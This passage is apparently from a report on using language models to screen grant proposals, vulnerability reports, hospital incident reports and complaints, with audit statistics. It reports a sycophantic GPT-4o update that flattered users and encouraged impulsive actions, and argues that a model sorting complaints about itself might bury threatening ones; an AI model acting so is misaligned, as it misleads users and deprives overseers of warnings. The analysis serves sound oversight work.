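The costs used earlier to set a threshold can show when a failure without a human check makes sense. As before, p is the probability that the overseer would want the submission, W is the cost of reading an unwanted one and L is the cost of losing a wanted one. Let C be the cost of a quick human check, and suppose for now that the person always judges correctly. Then the institution should

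- reject without a check if p < C ÷ L
- pass without a check if p > 1 − C ÷ W
- refer everything in between to a person.

Suppose losing a good submission is 19 times as bad as reading a poor one, and a quick human check takes a fifth as much effort as a full reading. If the model can refer submissions for that check, it should reject one on its own only when the chance that it is good is below about 1%, instead of the 5% calculated earlier, and pass one on its own only when that chance is above 80%. If the check misses half of the good submissions, the threshold for rejection rises to about 2%, because a less reliable check is worth less. Either way, people doing quick checks should take over most of the rejections the model would otherwise make alone.

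Such a rule saves a lot of work only if the model's confidence is high in many cases. Newman-Griffis and colleagues describe a study of whether software could take over some of the scoring in the British government's Research Excellence Framework, a periodic exercise in which more than 1,000 experts spent a year scoring universities' research, including 185,594 articles, books and other outputs. The study used conventional machine learning and data such as citation counts, because language models were not yet a serious alternative. The most plausible plan was to accept a predicted score only when the program's confidence in it was high.

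Only a small percentage of outputs met that condition, so the plan would have saved little time. Including journal citation rates would also have encouraged universities to favour prestigious journals, contrary to official policy. The researchers advised against using the system in the 2029 exercise. A funder might have a similar problem with language models, whose scores in the UKRI study agreed only weakly with those of experts. The model will decide few cases if the funder requires near-certainty, but with a lower threshold the "fail" group will contain good proposals that nobody reads.

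### What CRANE told its applicants

The network CRANE used a simpler rule in 2026, with no human check before rejection. In its call for cybersecurity projects, published on 15 June, CRANE (2026) told applicants, "We may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals." It added that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. Applications closed on 31 July, and CRANE expected to announce the results by 11 September.

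On 25 September, Times Higher Education reported that academics were dismayed that AI had rejected half of the proposals without a person reading them. The criticism also reached UKRI, and by 5 October CRANE had promised to review all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education.

CRANE could argue that it had kept its word, because it had disclosed that it might use AI and the panel could still rank the remaining proposals. But "initial assessment" could equally describe a check for missing documents, a score for reviewers to consider or an outright rejection, and applicants had little reason to expect it to mean rejection. The same document made the panel responsible for identifying unfundable applications, so applicants could reasonably have concluded that a person would make that judgement about every proposal.

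A useful notice would explain how the model's output could affect applicants. CRANE could have written that a language model would rank all the proposals and that nobody would read the lower half. Researchers could then have objected in June, when the process was still easy to change, or decided not to spend weeks on a 4,000-word application. Instead, CRANE had to repeat the review when the projects were due to begin. It had planned for them to start between October and December and finish by June 2027, so a long second review would leave the winners less time.

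The protest may also have depended on who the applicants were. The call invited research on how to avoid automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and how to keep "meaningful human control" when people work with AI, so the applicants knew the subject. They also belonged to a common network, and a trade newspaper covered their complaint. Someone whose complaint to a hospital or landlord goes unread has none of these advantages, and may never learn that a model screened it.

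Reassessing every proposal is fairer than reopening only the rejected half. If reviewers received only the rejected proposals, they would know the model's verdict on each one, which is what worried the readers at "la Caixa". CRANE also plans to keep a record of its decisions until March 2030, so it will have time to publish a count of the triage's false negatives.

### When a score counts as a decision

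Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when a person has given explicit consent. Even then, the person can usually demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues say the foundation uses readers partly in response to this article.

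In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder for an institution to avoid Article 22 by calling a model's output advice and leaving the decision to someone else. The case involved SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused credit to an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender took the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract.

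The ruling concerned credit, and it is less clear whether it applies to grants or complaints. By the same reasoning, though, an official who signs off whatever the model proposes doesn't turn an automated decision into a human one. Records of when officials override the model could then become legal evidence. Readers who restore 38% of the flagged proposals clearly don't always follow the score, but an office that had confirmed 5,000 rejections in a row would find it harder to show that it doesn't.

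British law is now more permissive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22, and the new rules came into force in February 2026. Organisations may generally automate significant decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive information such as health data. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, so a token signature shouldn't be enough here either.

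CRANE's triage would therefore not have been unlawful merely because a machine did it. It is harder to say whether losing a grant of up to £50,000 is significant enough for the safeguards to apply. It may not be for a professor with other funding. But CRANE allowed early-career researchers to request money for their own salaries, so a rejection could decide whether they had a job. If the safeguards did apply, applicants were entitled to a human review whether or not they protested.

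Another EU law, the AI Act, requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to disregard or reverse the output. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues don't think their screen is high-risk, but they adopted the principle anyway. The data protection rules may matter more for many institutions.

### Reasons and appeals

An applicant can't contest a rejection effectively without knowing the reason for it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in another credit case, involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be intelligible, and handing over a complex formula isn't enough.

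The "la Caixa" screen's results are difficult to explain to applicants because its models rely on statistical similarities to earlier proposals and have no criteria that the foundation could quote. The foundation therefore runs the models again to score each section separately, and to score the full proposal with one section left out. The score is 1 minus the probability that the proposal belongs to the bottom class. If leaving out the methods section lowers the score, that section was raising the proposal's score.

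In one published example, the score rose when the foundation left out the section on ethical and social issues. The applicant can learn from this which section lowered the score, but not why. The section might ignore a serious risk to patients, or it might use words that were common in weak proposals. An applicant who took the result literally would delete the section. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues call the lack of good explanations the system's major technical limitation, and want readers to supplement the charts with their own comments.

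When the researchers published their paper in 2024, applicants could not appeal a removal once the two readers had confirmed it. The researchers call this the major point of concern. Ordinary peer review at the foundation had no appeal either, but they argue that a screen has a greater need for one because its readers make only a superficial assessment and have an incentive to agree with the algorithm. An appeal to the same readers, who had seen the same flag, would do little about either problem. A new reader who doesn't know how the model classified the application would be a better choice.

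Even a good appeal process recovers only some of the good proposals that the screen rejects. If a quarter of the wrongly rejected applicants appeal and the new reader agrees with 60% of them, the process recovers 15% of those proposals. Applicants who appeal may also be more confident, or have an experienced colleague who encourages them. Someone who lost points for writing a hesitant proposal may be the least likely to appeal.

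## Complaints and incident reports, including those about AI systems

Appeals protect people who send warnings even less than they protect grant applicants. An applicant who hears nothing will eventually ask why, but a nurse who reports a faulty pump may assume that someone has dealt with it. Companies and researchers have published figures on how models sort reports of security flaws in software and reports of harm to hospital patients.

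### curl and the flood of AI-written reports

Many software makers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit). The free data-transfer tool curl, which has many billions of installations, had a bug bounty until the end of January 2026.

In a 2025 post that Willison reproduced, curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg wrote that the project had not yet seen one valid security report made with AI help. Chatbots were inventing functions and crashes and describing them confidently. Early in 2026, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*. By then, fewer than one report in twenty was useful, according to the summary of Stenberg's talk *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*. curl still accepts reports but stopped paying for them because a bounty "gives people too strong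 incentives" to make up problems, according to a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes large numbers of good AI-assisted vulnerability reports and few invented ones. Many concern real bugs that don't endanger security, and others are duplicates because several people run the same tools. Each report takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer.

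The curl project ended its bounty at about the time better models appeared, so its experience can't show which change improved the reports. It does show how quickly a screen can become outdated. In mid-2025, a filter that rejected anything resembling a chatbot's prose would have lost curl very little. By October 2026, the same filter would have held back many reports of real flaws.

Better reports haven't made the queue manageable at Microsoft either. In *Needle problem?*, Ellis (2026) relays figures from a Microsoft talk. Reports to the company have risen tenfold to about 10,000 a month, while the share with nothing to fix has fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%. An engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported flaw doesn't exist, so these reports take at least 2,400 hours a month, the full-time work of about 15 engineers. At an hour each, a tenth as many reports would have taken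 only 420 hours, even at the peak rate.

Some companies limit how many reports a person can send, which can also block good ones. Apple capped the number of reports a researcher can have open at once. The security startup Bynario had used an OpenAI model to find more than 50 possible flaws in macOS within three weeks, including one that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. According to Leong's *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (2026), which relays a Financial Times story, Apple's system blocked the report of that flaw because the firm had reached its limit. TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026) describes the reports only as held up, so this one may have been delayed rather than lost. No model judged the content, and a good screen might have picked this report out.

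### Platforms that close reports automatically

HackerOne runs bug bounty programs for other companies, and its AI screening can reject a report without a person reading it. According to HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*, an AI agent typically reviews each report within 5 to 15 minutes. The agent can forward the report to the validation team or leave it for a human analyst. If it has enough information and confidence, it can also close the report itself as a duplicate, spam, not applicable or informative. HackerOne's description doesn't include how many reports the agent closes this way or how many of those closures were mistakes.

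A closed report can harm the sender's reputation on the platform, and HackerOne also uses people's records to decide whose reports to prioritise. Lee explains in *Navigating the AI Wave* that past data help the company put a trusted researcher ahead of a new account that relies only on automated tools. This is a sensible way to predict quality, since experienced researchers probably send better reports. But one mistaken closure could also put a person's next report at a disadvantage, and a newcomer has no earlier record to offset it.

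Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes how the software company screens security reports a second time, after HackerOne's AI has screened them. Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. Reports that HackerOne's AI marks for validation go to Anthropic's model Claude, which assesses whether the flaw is real, who could exploit it and what access that attacker would already need. A separate run of Claude makes its own assessment before it is given the first one. The usual cost is about $2 per report.

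Elastic's system agreed with past human decisions on 85% of 764 reports. The company doesn't give its recall, but other figures allow a rough estimate. On a sample of 300 reports, accuracy reached 84% and precision 68%, and Elastic mentions elsewhere that the system rejects roughly 70% of reports at the analysis stage. Suppose it also rejected 70% of the sample. Out of every 100 reports, it would then let through 30, of which 20.4 would be valid and 9.6 invalid. An accuracy of 84% means 16 errors, so the other 6.4 errors must be valid reports that it rejected, and

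Recall = 20.4 ÷ (20.4 + 6.4) = 76%.

If the system instead let through 40 of every 100 reports, the same accuracy and precision would imply a recall of 89%, while letting through 20 would imply only 59%. The 85% figure is compatible with any of these.

Elastic doesn't lose all those reports, because a security engineer makes every final decision. The company concludes that the model's accuracy affects its efficiency but not its safety. That is true only if the engineers notice when a rejection is wrong. They see the model's full analysis before deciding, and screeners at MIT Solve followed a model more often when it gave reasons. This suggests that some wrong rejections would get past the engineers.

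Elastic also found that in more than 30% of analyses, early versions of its system adopted the sender's framing without checking it. A researcher who called a flaw "critical" could get a higher rating than one who described the same flaw modestly. Elastic had the second run look for this, and it caught this and other errors in about 15% of cases. But both runs use Claude, so they may miss some of the same errors.

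Splunk, another software company, has a stricter rule for rejections. Its system may label a report a duplicate only if it shares a root cause with another report and affects the same operation. It may label a behaviour intended only if documentation or other evidence confirms that. Otherwise, the case stays open. This prevents the system from rejecting an unusual report just because it seems implausible, but it leaves people with more open cases to resolve.

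Vendors' accuracy figures can be misleading when the reports that matter are rare. Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne, advertises that its model identifies the most severe reports with 98% accuracy. If 1% of reports were that severe, a model that never flagged any would be 99% accurate. The company may instead mean that its model catches 98% of the most severe reports (its recall), which would be excellent. Bugcrowd's staff also check every automated submission by hand.

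People also adjust their thresholds under this pressure. Ellis, who helped build Bugcrowd's queues, still agrees with the principle that a real vulnerability must never be dismissed, but says it requires an expert to spend time on every plausible report. One software maintainer, however, writes in Adventures in Nodeland that they would now rather push back too hard than accept another false report.

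### Ranking hospital incident reports

The best recall figures for a warning channel come from a Canadian hospital system. *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation* (Chen, Islam and colleagues, 2026) used 101,239 incident reports that staff filed between 2017 and 2025. Safety specialists picked out 2,675 of them for a committee, which judged that 1,037, about 1% of all the reports, described serious harm or death.

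The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, to rank reports by severity. They tested it on a fifth of the reports, about 20,250, of which roughly 207 were serious. The top 200 in the model's ranking contained 77% of the serious reports. When the researchers ranked the same reports by the severity staff chose when filing them, the top 200 contained only 21% of the serious ones.

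This is far better than any result for grant proposals, for two fairly clear reasons. Serious harm has usually happened by the time someone files the report, so the text can mention a death or an emergency operation. The model also learned from many of the hospital system's own decisions, while the models in the UKRI study had only general instructions. Results were similar in a later test, where the model was trained on the oldest reports and tested on the newest.

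The weakness is that the committee never saw the other 98,564 reports. Chen and colleagues counted all of them as not serious, though they acknowledge that some may have been. If specialists overlooked a serious report and the model also ranked it low, the researchers counted the model's decision as correct. Suppose one in 500 of the unreviewed reports in the test was serious and the model put none of these in its top 200. The number of serious reports would rise from 207 to about 246, and recall would fall from 77% to 65%.

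Recall in the top 200 was 83% on the smaller set of reports that the committee had judged. The committee's labels are more reliable, but the test was easier because 200 reports made up more than a third of the set. Neither test shows how the model would perform in daily use, or at a hospital where people write reports differently.

The definition of "serious" also affects the ranking. The researchers trained the model to rank near misses, where staff prevented the harm, below events that harmed patients. That suits a hospital that has to investigate deaths. But a screen that ranks by harm alone will put a report that a nurse noticed a tenfold overdose in time far down the list, even though it may be the last warning before a patient dies.

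### What carries over from peer review

The studies of papers and proposals showed that models favour confident wording and prestigious senders, and that different models make many of the same errors. These findings probably apply in some form to complaints, because the same kinds of model read them. The number of good submissions lost is much harder to apply to complaints.

Serious warnings are rarer than good proposals. SecurityBrief UK's *HackerOne launches h1 Validation to tackle AI flaws* (2026) reports that about 25% of findings on HackerOne's platform were confirmed as exploitable. By contrast, only 1% of the Canadian incident reports were serious.

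Missing a real vulnerability report also does more harm, because the flaw stays open to attackers. Ellis adds that the researcher may stop reporting, and that the next person to find the flaw may not report it. Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the programming language Go, disagrees about software. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda argues that anyone, including the software's maintainers, can now run a model that finds such flaws, so one outsider's report has lost much of its value. This argument is good where others can repeat the search, but it doesn't apply to an incident that only one nurse saw.

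People who write complaints are also more varied, and some write with the typing errors and strong emotion that changed models' medical advice. Many people complain only once, so a system that relies on the sender's record would have no record to use for them.

Finally, outcomes are seldom on record. The Canadian hospitals had no committee verdict on 97% of their incident reports.

An overseer can sometimes check the warning in a complaint directly, while the value of a research idea may stay uncertain for years. When a report looks plausible, Elastic's system builds an isolated copy of the software and tries the attack, which works about half the time. A failed attack isn't conclusive, because the copy may differ from the sender's setup, but it is better evidence than how well the report is written. A hospital could likewise have a technician test the pump.

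### Fifty serious reports among 100,000

Suppose a regulator receives 100,000 incident reports a year, of which 50 are serious. Its screen has a recall of 90%, better than the 77% in the Canadian study, and staff read the 5,000 reports that the screen lets through.

| | Let through | Held back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not serious | 4,955 | 94,995 | 99,950 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

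Of the reports the screen holds back, 99.995% are not serious, but the other five describe serious dangers. Staff find about one serious report in every 111 they read, so the work will seem tedious even though the screen is doing well.

At five minutes each, reading all 95,000 rejected reports would take about 7,900 hours, or nearly 1,600 hours for each of the five serious ones among them. Lowering the threshold would be more efficient. If the model's scores for serious and other reports follow two bell curves of equal width, the regulator could raise recall from 90% to 98% by letting through about 19,000 reports in total. That would recover four of the five serious reports, at roughly 290 hours of reading each. Finding the last one would take another 6,700 hours. Whether 290 hours is too much depends on the danger, but it is a small amount of time if the device could kill several patients.

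Defenders of screens can reply that without sorting, nobody would read most of these reports. If the regulator's staff have time for 5,000 and choose them at random, they will find two or three serious reports instead of 45. Even reading 20,000 would turn up only ten. Reading in order of arrival would do no better than choosing at random, and the severity that senders chose was a poor guide in the Canadian study. Chen and colleagues cite a real example of high volume, more than 4.4 million patient-safety reports in England between 2020 and 2022.

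The reply is convincing about the total number of serious reports found, but less so about which dangers go unnoticed. A screen can find many more serious reports than random reading does and still be worse at finding a new kind of danger. Suppose a new kind of pump fails in an unfamiliar way and 20 nurses report it. Staff who read a random 5% of all reports have a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the model doesn't recognise the fault as serious, it may hold back all 20, and do so again next year. Its recall could still be 90% or more in a test on past reports, because those reports wouldn't include the new fault.

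### Objections at an AI company

AI developers also receive warnings, and their staff can overrule good ones even when no language model has screened them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

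OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the human feedback the company had before the release. Users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on answers. Small groups of users try a new version while OpenAI compares their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. Expert testers also talk to each new model and report whether anything seems wrong.

The users seemed to like the update and the automatic tests looked good, but some testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the testers explicitly reported sycophancy, partly because some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone. It released the update and later wrote that this "was the wrong call."

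The people who made the decision knew about the testers' objection and gave more weight to the numbers, so a screen with perfect recall would not have helped. A summary could easily have made matters worse. A model grouping the testers' comments into themes would most likely have put the objection under "tone and style", which sounds like a matter of taste.

OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A rating is a very short submission that usually nobody reads individually. A thumbs-down for encouraging a dangerous decision counts as much as one for a disliked joke, and thumbs-up clicks from many users who enjoy agreement can outweigh both.

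OpenAI has since promised to block a release on testers' judgement even when the ratings look good. This is probably the right kind of remedy, because it settles in advance that an objection can stop a release. The company also planned an extra test phase in which volunteers could give direct feedback before a release.

OpenAI's account covers ratings, testers and early user feedback. It doesn't describe how the company handles formal concerns from staff or appeals from users, or whether a model sorts people's written comments, so outsiders can't use it to estimate how many objections get lost. For them to make that estimate, a developer would have to publish how many written reports it receives, how many of them a person reads, and what a model may do with the rest.

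### When a model sorts complaints about itself

If a developer uses its own model to sort complaints about that model, the model may hold back complaints that threaten it or the developer. The argument that follows is inferred from related evidence, not from a test in which models judged complaints about themselves.

The strongest part of the argument holds even if the model is unbiased. The developer pays for people to read reports, but its users bear much of the harm when a serious report goes unread, so the developer has a reason to hold back more reports than users would want. If missing a serious report is 99 times as bad as a wasted reading for everyone together, but only nine times as bad for the developer, the developer will want people to read only reports with more than a 10% chance of being serious. Its users would want people to read every report above 1%.

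This conflict existed before language models. Ellis points out that Microsoft makes its software, judges reports about it, fixes the flaws and pays the rewards. Human staff can also dismiss complaints, but a model lets a company apply one threshold to every complaint at little cost, and the people who complain can't see where it is set.

The model may also fail to recognise its own mistakes. Suppose a user complains that a chatbot praised a plan to stop taking medication, and includes the conversation. A model whose training rewarded such answers might classify the conversation as supportive and the complaint as minor. The same flaw would affect both the answer and the judgement of the complaint, so this could happen even if the model weren't trying to protect itself.

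Some evidence suggests that models may be only weakly biased against complaints about themselves. Models' preference for their own text over other models' text was small or absent in several studies, and the evidence that they penalise critical statements is thin. Elastic's early system had the opposite problem and accepted the claims in reports too readily. A model that tends to agree with whoever is writing might overrate complaints about itself. But a developer could train a model to agree with users in conversation and still give complaints about itself a low priority score in a queue.

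Using another company's model would reduce the risk of a shared blind spot but not remove it, because different models make many of the same mistakes. The developer would also still set the threshold. A more direct safeguard is to let people mark on the form that their complaint is about the AI system or the company that runs it, and to send those complaints to a person outside the product team. The sender should mark this, since a model that failed to recognise a complaint as serious might also fail to recognise what it was about. Some people would tick the box just to reach a human. Others wouldn't know that an AI system had caused their problem, so staff would still need to check the ordinary queue for such complaints.

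## Testing a screen with paired copies

Many institutions have too few records of past outcomes to calculate their screen's recall, but they can still find out whether wording or a sender's identity changes its decisions. In a paired-copy test, an auditor gives the screen two versions of one submission that differ in a single feature and compares the decisions. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the submission deserves to pass, because two versions with the same content should get the same decision.

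### Origins in hiring research

Economists developed this design to study discrimination by employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, some under distinctively White names and some under distinctively Black ones. Researchers call this kind of experiment a correspondence audit. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that the résumés with White names got 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points.

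*Computer says 'no'* (2023) used the method on ChatGPT. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used it on several models that assessed applications for teaching jobs, and found moderate differences by race and gender. Unlike an employer, a model that starts each task afresh has no memory of the first copy when it assesses the second.

Reading a model's stated reasons cannot replace this test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 judge 2,500 loan applications in two versions that differed in the applicant's stated religion. The model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In the rest, it justified opposite decisions with the same financial figures.

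### The procedure

1. Draw a random sample of recent submissions, including some that the screen held back.
2. Choose one feature to change. Write down in advance which statistical test to use and how large an effect would matter.
3. Make two versions of each submission that differ only in that feature.
4. Ask people who don't know the purpose of the test to look for differences in content.
5. Run each version several times with the model, prompt and threshold that the institution really uses.
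6. Compare how many submissions pass in each version, then compare the scores.
7. Repeat the test for other features, and again whenever the screen changes.

The auditor should compare both decisions and scores, because if a model rates nearly everything far above the threshold, as Gemma 3 27B did, a bias shows only in the scores. If a screen passes the top half of a ranking instead of using a fixed score, the auditor should place one version at a time among ordinary submissions and see whether it passes, because two copies in the same ranking would compete with each other.

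A random sample matters because a bias most easily changes the screen's decision on submissions near the threshold. An auditor who tested only those would need fewer pairs to find the bias, but would overestimate its effect on submissions as a whole.

### Changing one feature and nothing else

| Feature | How to change it | What could spoil the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Add or remove words such as "may" and "clearly" | The claim itself becomes weaker |
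| Dialect | Have a speaker of the dialect rewrite the text | The new version adds or loses a detail |
| Typing errors | Swap or drop letters at a fixed rate | An error changes a dose or a name |
| Model rewriting | Have a model edit the text without extra information | The model adds an argument |
| Author identity | Replace the name, employer or rank | A job title may be real evidence |
| Criticism of the operator | Change the accused from a supplier to the office that runs the screen | The office may have no power over the supplier |

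Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) show in *Before a Human Reads the Name* why it matters to change only one feature. They had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1% to 3%. But the versions differed in their descriptions as well as in names, titles and pronouns. A man might be a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager". The researchers separated these effects on 300 résumés. In the cases where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained only about a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions explained the rest.

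The model must also detect the difference between the copies. Keita and colleagues asked four models which ethnic group each applicant seemed to belong to. The models gave the intended answer at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants, but only 48% of the time for Native Americans. If a test found no bias against Native Americans, the reason might be that the models missed the cue.

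Using a model to write the versions takes little effort but can introduce other changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors when asked to change something else, such as whether a text sounded positive. If an auditor compared an original complaint with a model's hedged version, the corrected spelling could therefore hide a penalty for the hedges.

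Their remedy is to have the model rewrite a confident original as a hedged version, then rewrite that version as a confident one. The auditor ignores the original and compares the two rewrites, which both have corrected spelling. This works if the unintended changes are similar in both directions and affect the score equally. Adding hedges might make sentences clumsy in a way that removing them doesn't, so people still need to read some of the pairs. The 504-paper study used a similar safeguard by making both the confident and the hedged versions rewrites.

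### Why each version needs several runs

To measure how much a model's scores for one text vary, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had six models review each of ten papers ten times. The standard deviation of the ratings for one paper ranged from 0.48 points for GPT-5.5 to 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, on a 10-point scale.

Suppose a submission's average score is a quarter of a point above the threshold, and its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The screen will pass it on about 69% of runs, so two identical copies, run once each, will get different decisions 43% of the time (2 × 0.69 × 0.31). An auditor who tested one such pair, running each version once, could easily mistake chance for an effect of wording. If the screen averages ten runs for each copy, the rate of different decisions falls to 11%.

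How much a model's verdicts vary between runs depends on the task. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) asked two small OpenAI models which of two answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's usual one, and a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50. The answers were deliberately close in quality, which made the test hard. In *ListQA* (2026), by contrast, a model that scored lists of factual answers gave 86% to 90% of them the same score in all five runs. Judging whether a proposal is original is probably more like the first task.

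Many models have a "temperature" setting that controls how randomly they choose words. Gao and colleagues set it to zero and describe the decisions as deterministic, but Yagubyan found that a zero setting reduced inconsistency without eliminating it. A screen could also make the same wrong decision every time, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures a model's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people.

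The auditor should use the same number of runs per decision as in normal use. If the institution runs its model once per submission, averaging ten runs into one decision would test a steadier screen than the one people face. The auditor can instead make ten separate decisions on each version and record the share that pass. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), increasing the runs from one to ten reduced the smallest difference a test could reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. But ten runs on each version of a complaint still test only one pair, so the analysis must not count them as ten pairs.

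### Could the difference be chance?

In an invented example, a complaints office tests 200 pairs, and the screen makes one decision on each version. Thirty complaints pass only in the confident version, and ten pass only in the hedged version.

| | Hedged version passes | Hedged version held back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident version passes | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Confident version held back | 10 | 90 | 100 |
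| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The 160 complaints with the same decision in both versions don't show which wording the screen favours. If wording made no difference, each of the other 40 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. With b complaints passing only in one version and c only in the other,

z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c) = (30 − 10) ÷ √40 = 3.16.

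A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 0.16% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 5%, so the office has strong evidence that wording affects the decisions.

The sign test uses the same idea and calculates the coin-toss probabilities exactly. The chance of 30 or more heads, or 10 or fewer, in 40 tosses is 0.22%. The sign test also works for scores. The auditor counts how often each version scored higher and ignores ties.

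Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several ways to do the calculation. They found that the exact method is too cautious and misses real differences, and they recommended a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Here that gives 0.222% − 0.077% = 0.145%. The choice of method doesn't matter in this example, but it can when few decisions differ.

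The net effect is (30 − 10) ÷ 200, or 10 percentage points. Half of the confident versions pass, compared with 40% of the hedged ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 4 to 16 points. The office should report this difference as well as the three-to-one split, because the same split among four complaints in 200 would change the pass rate by only one point.

Testing many features raises the risk of a false alarm. A simple correction for six features is to require a p-value below 5% ÷ 6, or 0.83%, which the example still meets. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for racial bias, and two of their significant results were no longer significant after this correction.

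### How many pairs to test

A smaller effect needs many more pairs. Let e be the true difference in pass rates and d the share of pairs in which the versions get different decisions. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the auditor needs about

N = 7.85 × (d − e²) ÷ e²

pairs, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². This is the standard formula for paired decisions, which Kotawala (2026) explains in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*.

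| True difference in pass rates | Pairs needed if 20% get different decisions | Pairs needed if 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 150 | 70 |
| 5 points | 620 | 310 |
| 3 points | 1,740 | 860 |
| 1 point | 15,700 | 7,800 |

The office's 200 pairs were enough to detect a 10-point effect, but would detect a 3-point effect only about 16% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues found biases of about 3 to 5 points in their hiring test. A steadier screen needs fewer pairs because fewer decisions differ by chance, which is another reason to repeat runs.

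Kotawala warns that sample-size software is easy to misuse. Three of the five formulas and tools examined give half the correct number if a user takes the result for two unrelated groups and then adjusts it for pairing. In one example, the auditor would test 515 pairs instead of 1,028.

Small tests also support only limited conclusions. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing models' fairness, reports no significance test for any group with fewer than 25 pairs. It calculates that reliably detecting even a three-to-one split takes about 30 pairs with different outcomes, which a set of 50 pairs would contain only if 60% of them differed.

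### Effects too small to matter

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that a screen is fair, since the test may have been too small. To show that it is fair, the office must first choose the largest difference it would tolerate, then show that the whole plausible range for the true difference lies within that limit. If the limit is 3 points, the two copies get different decisions in 20% of pairs, and the screen has no bias, the office needs about 1,900 pairs for an 80% chance of success. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a formula that yields about 1,400 pairs, which would give only about a 60% chance.

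Very large tests can detect differences too small to matter in practice. Gao and colleagues used 24,024 pairs per model, enough to detect that Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black-sounding names by 0.37 percentage points. That difference is far smaller than the usual disagreement between human reviewers.

Even though human readers are inconsistent, a small bias in the screen still matters because it keeps hurting the same group. If a regulator receives 50,000 hedged reports a year, and the screen is one percentage point less likely to pass a report when it is hedged, the screen holds back 500 more of them. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many of those reports are serious and whether human readers would do better. The regulator can measure human bias with the same pairs by giving each reader only one version of a report, chosen at random.

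### Submissions with a known right answer

A paired-copy test can't detect a screen that handles both versions equally badly. If the screen holds back both the confident and the hedged report of a dangerous pump, the pair counts as agreement. The office therefore also needs to plant submissions whose correct handling it already knows.

The office could write a report in which a nurse notices a tenfold overdose just in time, send it through the screen and see whether it reaches a person. Unlike past records, planted reports can describe dangers that haven't happened yet. Some should be trivial, because otherwise a screen that passes everything would get a perfect result. The office can also combine this method with paired copies by planting each serious report in a confident and a hedged version.

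Success on a few planted reports is weak evidence that a screen works. A screen that misses 10% of serious reports would still pass on all 30 in a planted set about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). To rule out a miss rate of 1% with similar confidence, the office would need about 300 planted reports with no misses.

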